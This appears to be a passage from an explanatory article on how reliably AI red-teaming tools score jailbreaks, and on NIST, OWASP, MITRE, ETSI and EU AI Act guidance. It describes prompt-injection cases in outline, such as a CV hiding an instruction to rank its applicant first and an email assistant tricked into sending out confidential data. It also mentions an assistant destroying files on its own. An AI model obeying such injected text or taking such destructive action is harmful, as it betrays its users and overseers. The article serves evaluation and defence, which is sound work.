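A company could thus have reported a jailbreak rate of 8% or 55% for the same model, depending on which scanner it used. Much of the difference must come from the prompts, but the scanners also misclassified some attacks. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' results. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was garak's, at 37%. If all of those errors were missed attacks, a true success rate of 40% would appear as 25%.

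Some of the mistakes came from simple string matching. One detector treated any answer containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one that offered to write unethical content. Another missed a jailbreak because it required a colon after a character's name. The scanners that used a language model as the judge were more reliable overall but made odder mistakes. In one case, the target gave both a refusal and a harmful answer, as the attack prompt had instructed. The judge identified the harmful part but classified the answer as safe because it contained a refusal.

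These figures are for versions from the second half of 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. All four tools have changed since then. For example, Giskard has added attacks that adapt over several messages.

### Who checks the scorers?

CSET's later review covered 23 resources, of which 18 could run tests and five only helped testers prepare them. It found AI scorers in over half of the tools that could run tests. None had explicit support for scoring by people, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the scores were. That last finding may be slightly too harsh, because Brokman and colleagues had noted in 2024 that PyRIT offered a way to evaluate its scorers, though this is different from publishing the results of such evaluations.

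CSET also argues that each tool has a built-in threat model. For example, a tool that tests whether an assistant can be tricked into emailing confidential data assumes a malicious outsider. It doesn't test whether the assistant might destroy important files on its own while working for an honest user. A team that chooses a tool before defining its own threats may therefore test only for those the tool's designer had in mind.

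Both garak and PyRIT now measure their scorers against labelled answers. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by their F1 score, which is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision, the share of flagged answers that really are failures, and R is recall, the share of failures that the detector flags. A detector with an F1 above 0.8 is rated "excellent". Some detectors have no score yet, and language models supplied some of the labels, so a detector and its labels may share mistakes.

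An F1 score also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If half of 1,000 labelled answers are failures, its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.9. On a model that fails only 50 times in 1,000, the same detector flags 45 real failures and 95 good answers. Its precision falls to 32% and its F1 to 0.47, which is only "moderate" on garak's scale. Counting the flagged answers would also suggest 140 failures instead of 50. A detector that looks excellent on a balanced test set can therefore be misleading on models that rarely fail, which are the ones developers most want to measure.

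For PyRIT, Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ObjectiveScorerMetrics* compares a scorer's true-or-false verdicts with the majority vote of human raters. For scores on a scale, Microsoft reports Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each label 10% of answers harmful. By chance they would disagree on about 18% of answers. If they actually disagree on 9%, alpha is 0.5. Microsoft's scale calls that weak agreement, although the two raters gave the same label to 91% of the answers. Microsoft calculates alpha for the human raters alone as well, which is useful because a scorer can't be expected to agree with people who disagree among themselves.

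Scoring errors matter more in long attacks because the scorer has more chances to make them. Microsoft (2026) explains that a "true" verdict immediately ends a multi-turn attack, so a mistaken one can also stop the test before it finds a real weakness.

A scorer may also give no verdict, for example when the judging model refuses to discuss the answer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* leaves an answer unscored if Inspect can't interpret the judge's verdict. That is better than guessing, but teams should report how many answers are unscored. If 10 of 80 scored answers are harmful and another 20 are unscored, the measured rate is 12.5%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

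Inspect can also calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for repeated attempts at the same task being alike. With m attempts per task and a correlation ρ between them, the usual variance is too small by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 25 attempts at each of five tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the variance of the average result is 13 times what it would be if all the attempts were independent. The 125 attempts then give about as much information as ten independent ones, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance.

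### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and MITRE

Official guidance acknowledges that there is no complete defence. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list three types of defence against evasion of classifiers that have remained effective: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which proves that no permitted change to an input can alter a model's output. All three have drawbacks and limits. For generative models, they describe training, filters and prompting techniques, but conclude that current measures don't fully protect against prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted content. They mention using several models with different permissions as one option, as the dual-model designs do.

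OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common website weaknesses, publishes a similar list for language model applications. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, includes instructions hidden in images, and doubts that any foolproof prevention exists. Excessive agency is sixth, and Giskard's *Excessive Agency* summarises it as giving a language model too much functionality, permission or autonomy. In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agents, which begins with hijacking of an agent's goals and includes poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents.

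These lists help a team check that it hasn't forgotten a type of attack, but they don't measure anything. A company can't claim to have dealt with prompt injection just because it ran one test with that label. The labels can also go out of date. garak tags its agent probe with numbers 1, 7 and 8 of the OWASP list. Numbers 7 and 8 fit the probe well in the 2023 edition, where they were insecure plugins and excessive agency, but in the 2025 edition they are leaked system prompts and weaknesses in stored embeddings. A report that groups results by number could therefore wrongly show that a team tested for the two 2025 risks.

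The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques with case studies and possible countermeasures. It covers evasion of classifiers as well as jailbreaks, direct and indirect prompt injection, and attacks on agents. It is mainly useful for planning, because it helps a team think through a whole attack. For the email assistant, that would include how the stranger finds the user's address, gets the instruction into the context, and receives the stolen file. Like the OWASP lists, ATLAS doesn't include estimates of how often a technique works or how much a countermeasure helps.

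Formal standards have started to include the newer attacks too. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement, and it addresses both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. It requires security testing before release but sets no maximum attack success rate. Omitting a limit is probably sensible while the measurements are so unreliable, but two companies can therefore follow the standard and have very different levels of protection.

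### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 is the part of the EU's AI Act that deals most directly with adversarial attacks. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

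Nearly everything on this list could appear in a paper on classifiers. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which fits a classifier that misreads a road sign better than a jailbroken chatbot that gives an accurate but forbidden answer. The article does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection.

The list isn't exhaustive, though, and a broader sentence before it requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". A job applicant might, for example, hide an instruction in a CV telling the employer's AI system to rank it first. The sentence seems to cover this indirect injection, because the applicant is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. Whether it covers a jailbreak by the employer's own staff is less clear, because they are allowed to use the system. An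 ordinary email assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it.

Article 15 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European standards bodies have been drafting one on cybersecurity, and its treatment of prompt injection could have more practical effect than the wording of the article.

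The Act already places a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to test those models with adversarial attacks and document the results, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. This duty suits jailbreaks better than Article 15 does, because it concerns serious risks from the model itself, whoever is using it. But it falls on the model's developer, so a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model still has to find out for itself what a stranger's message can make the assistant do.
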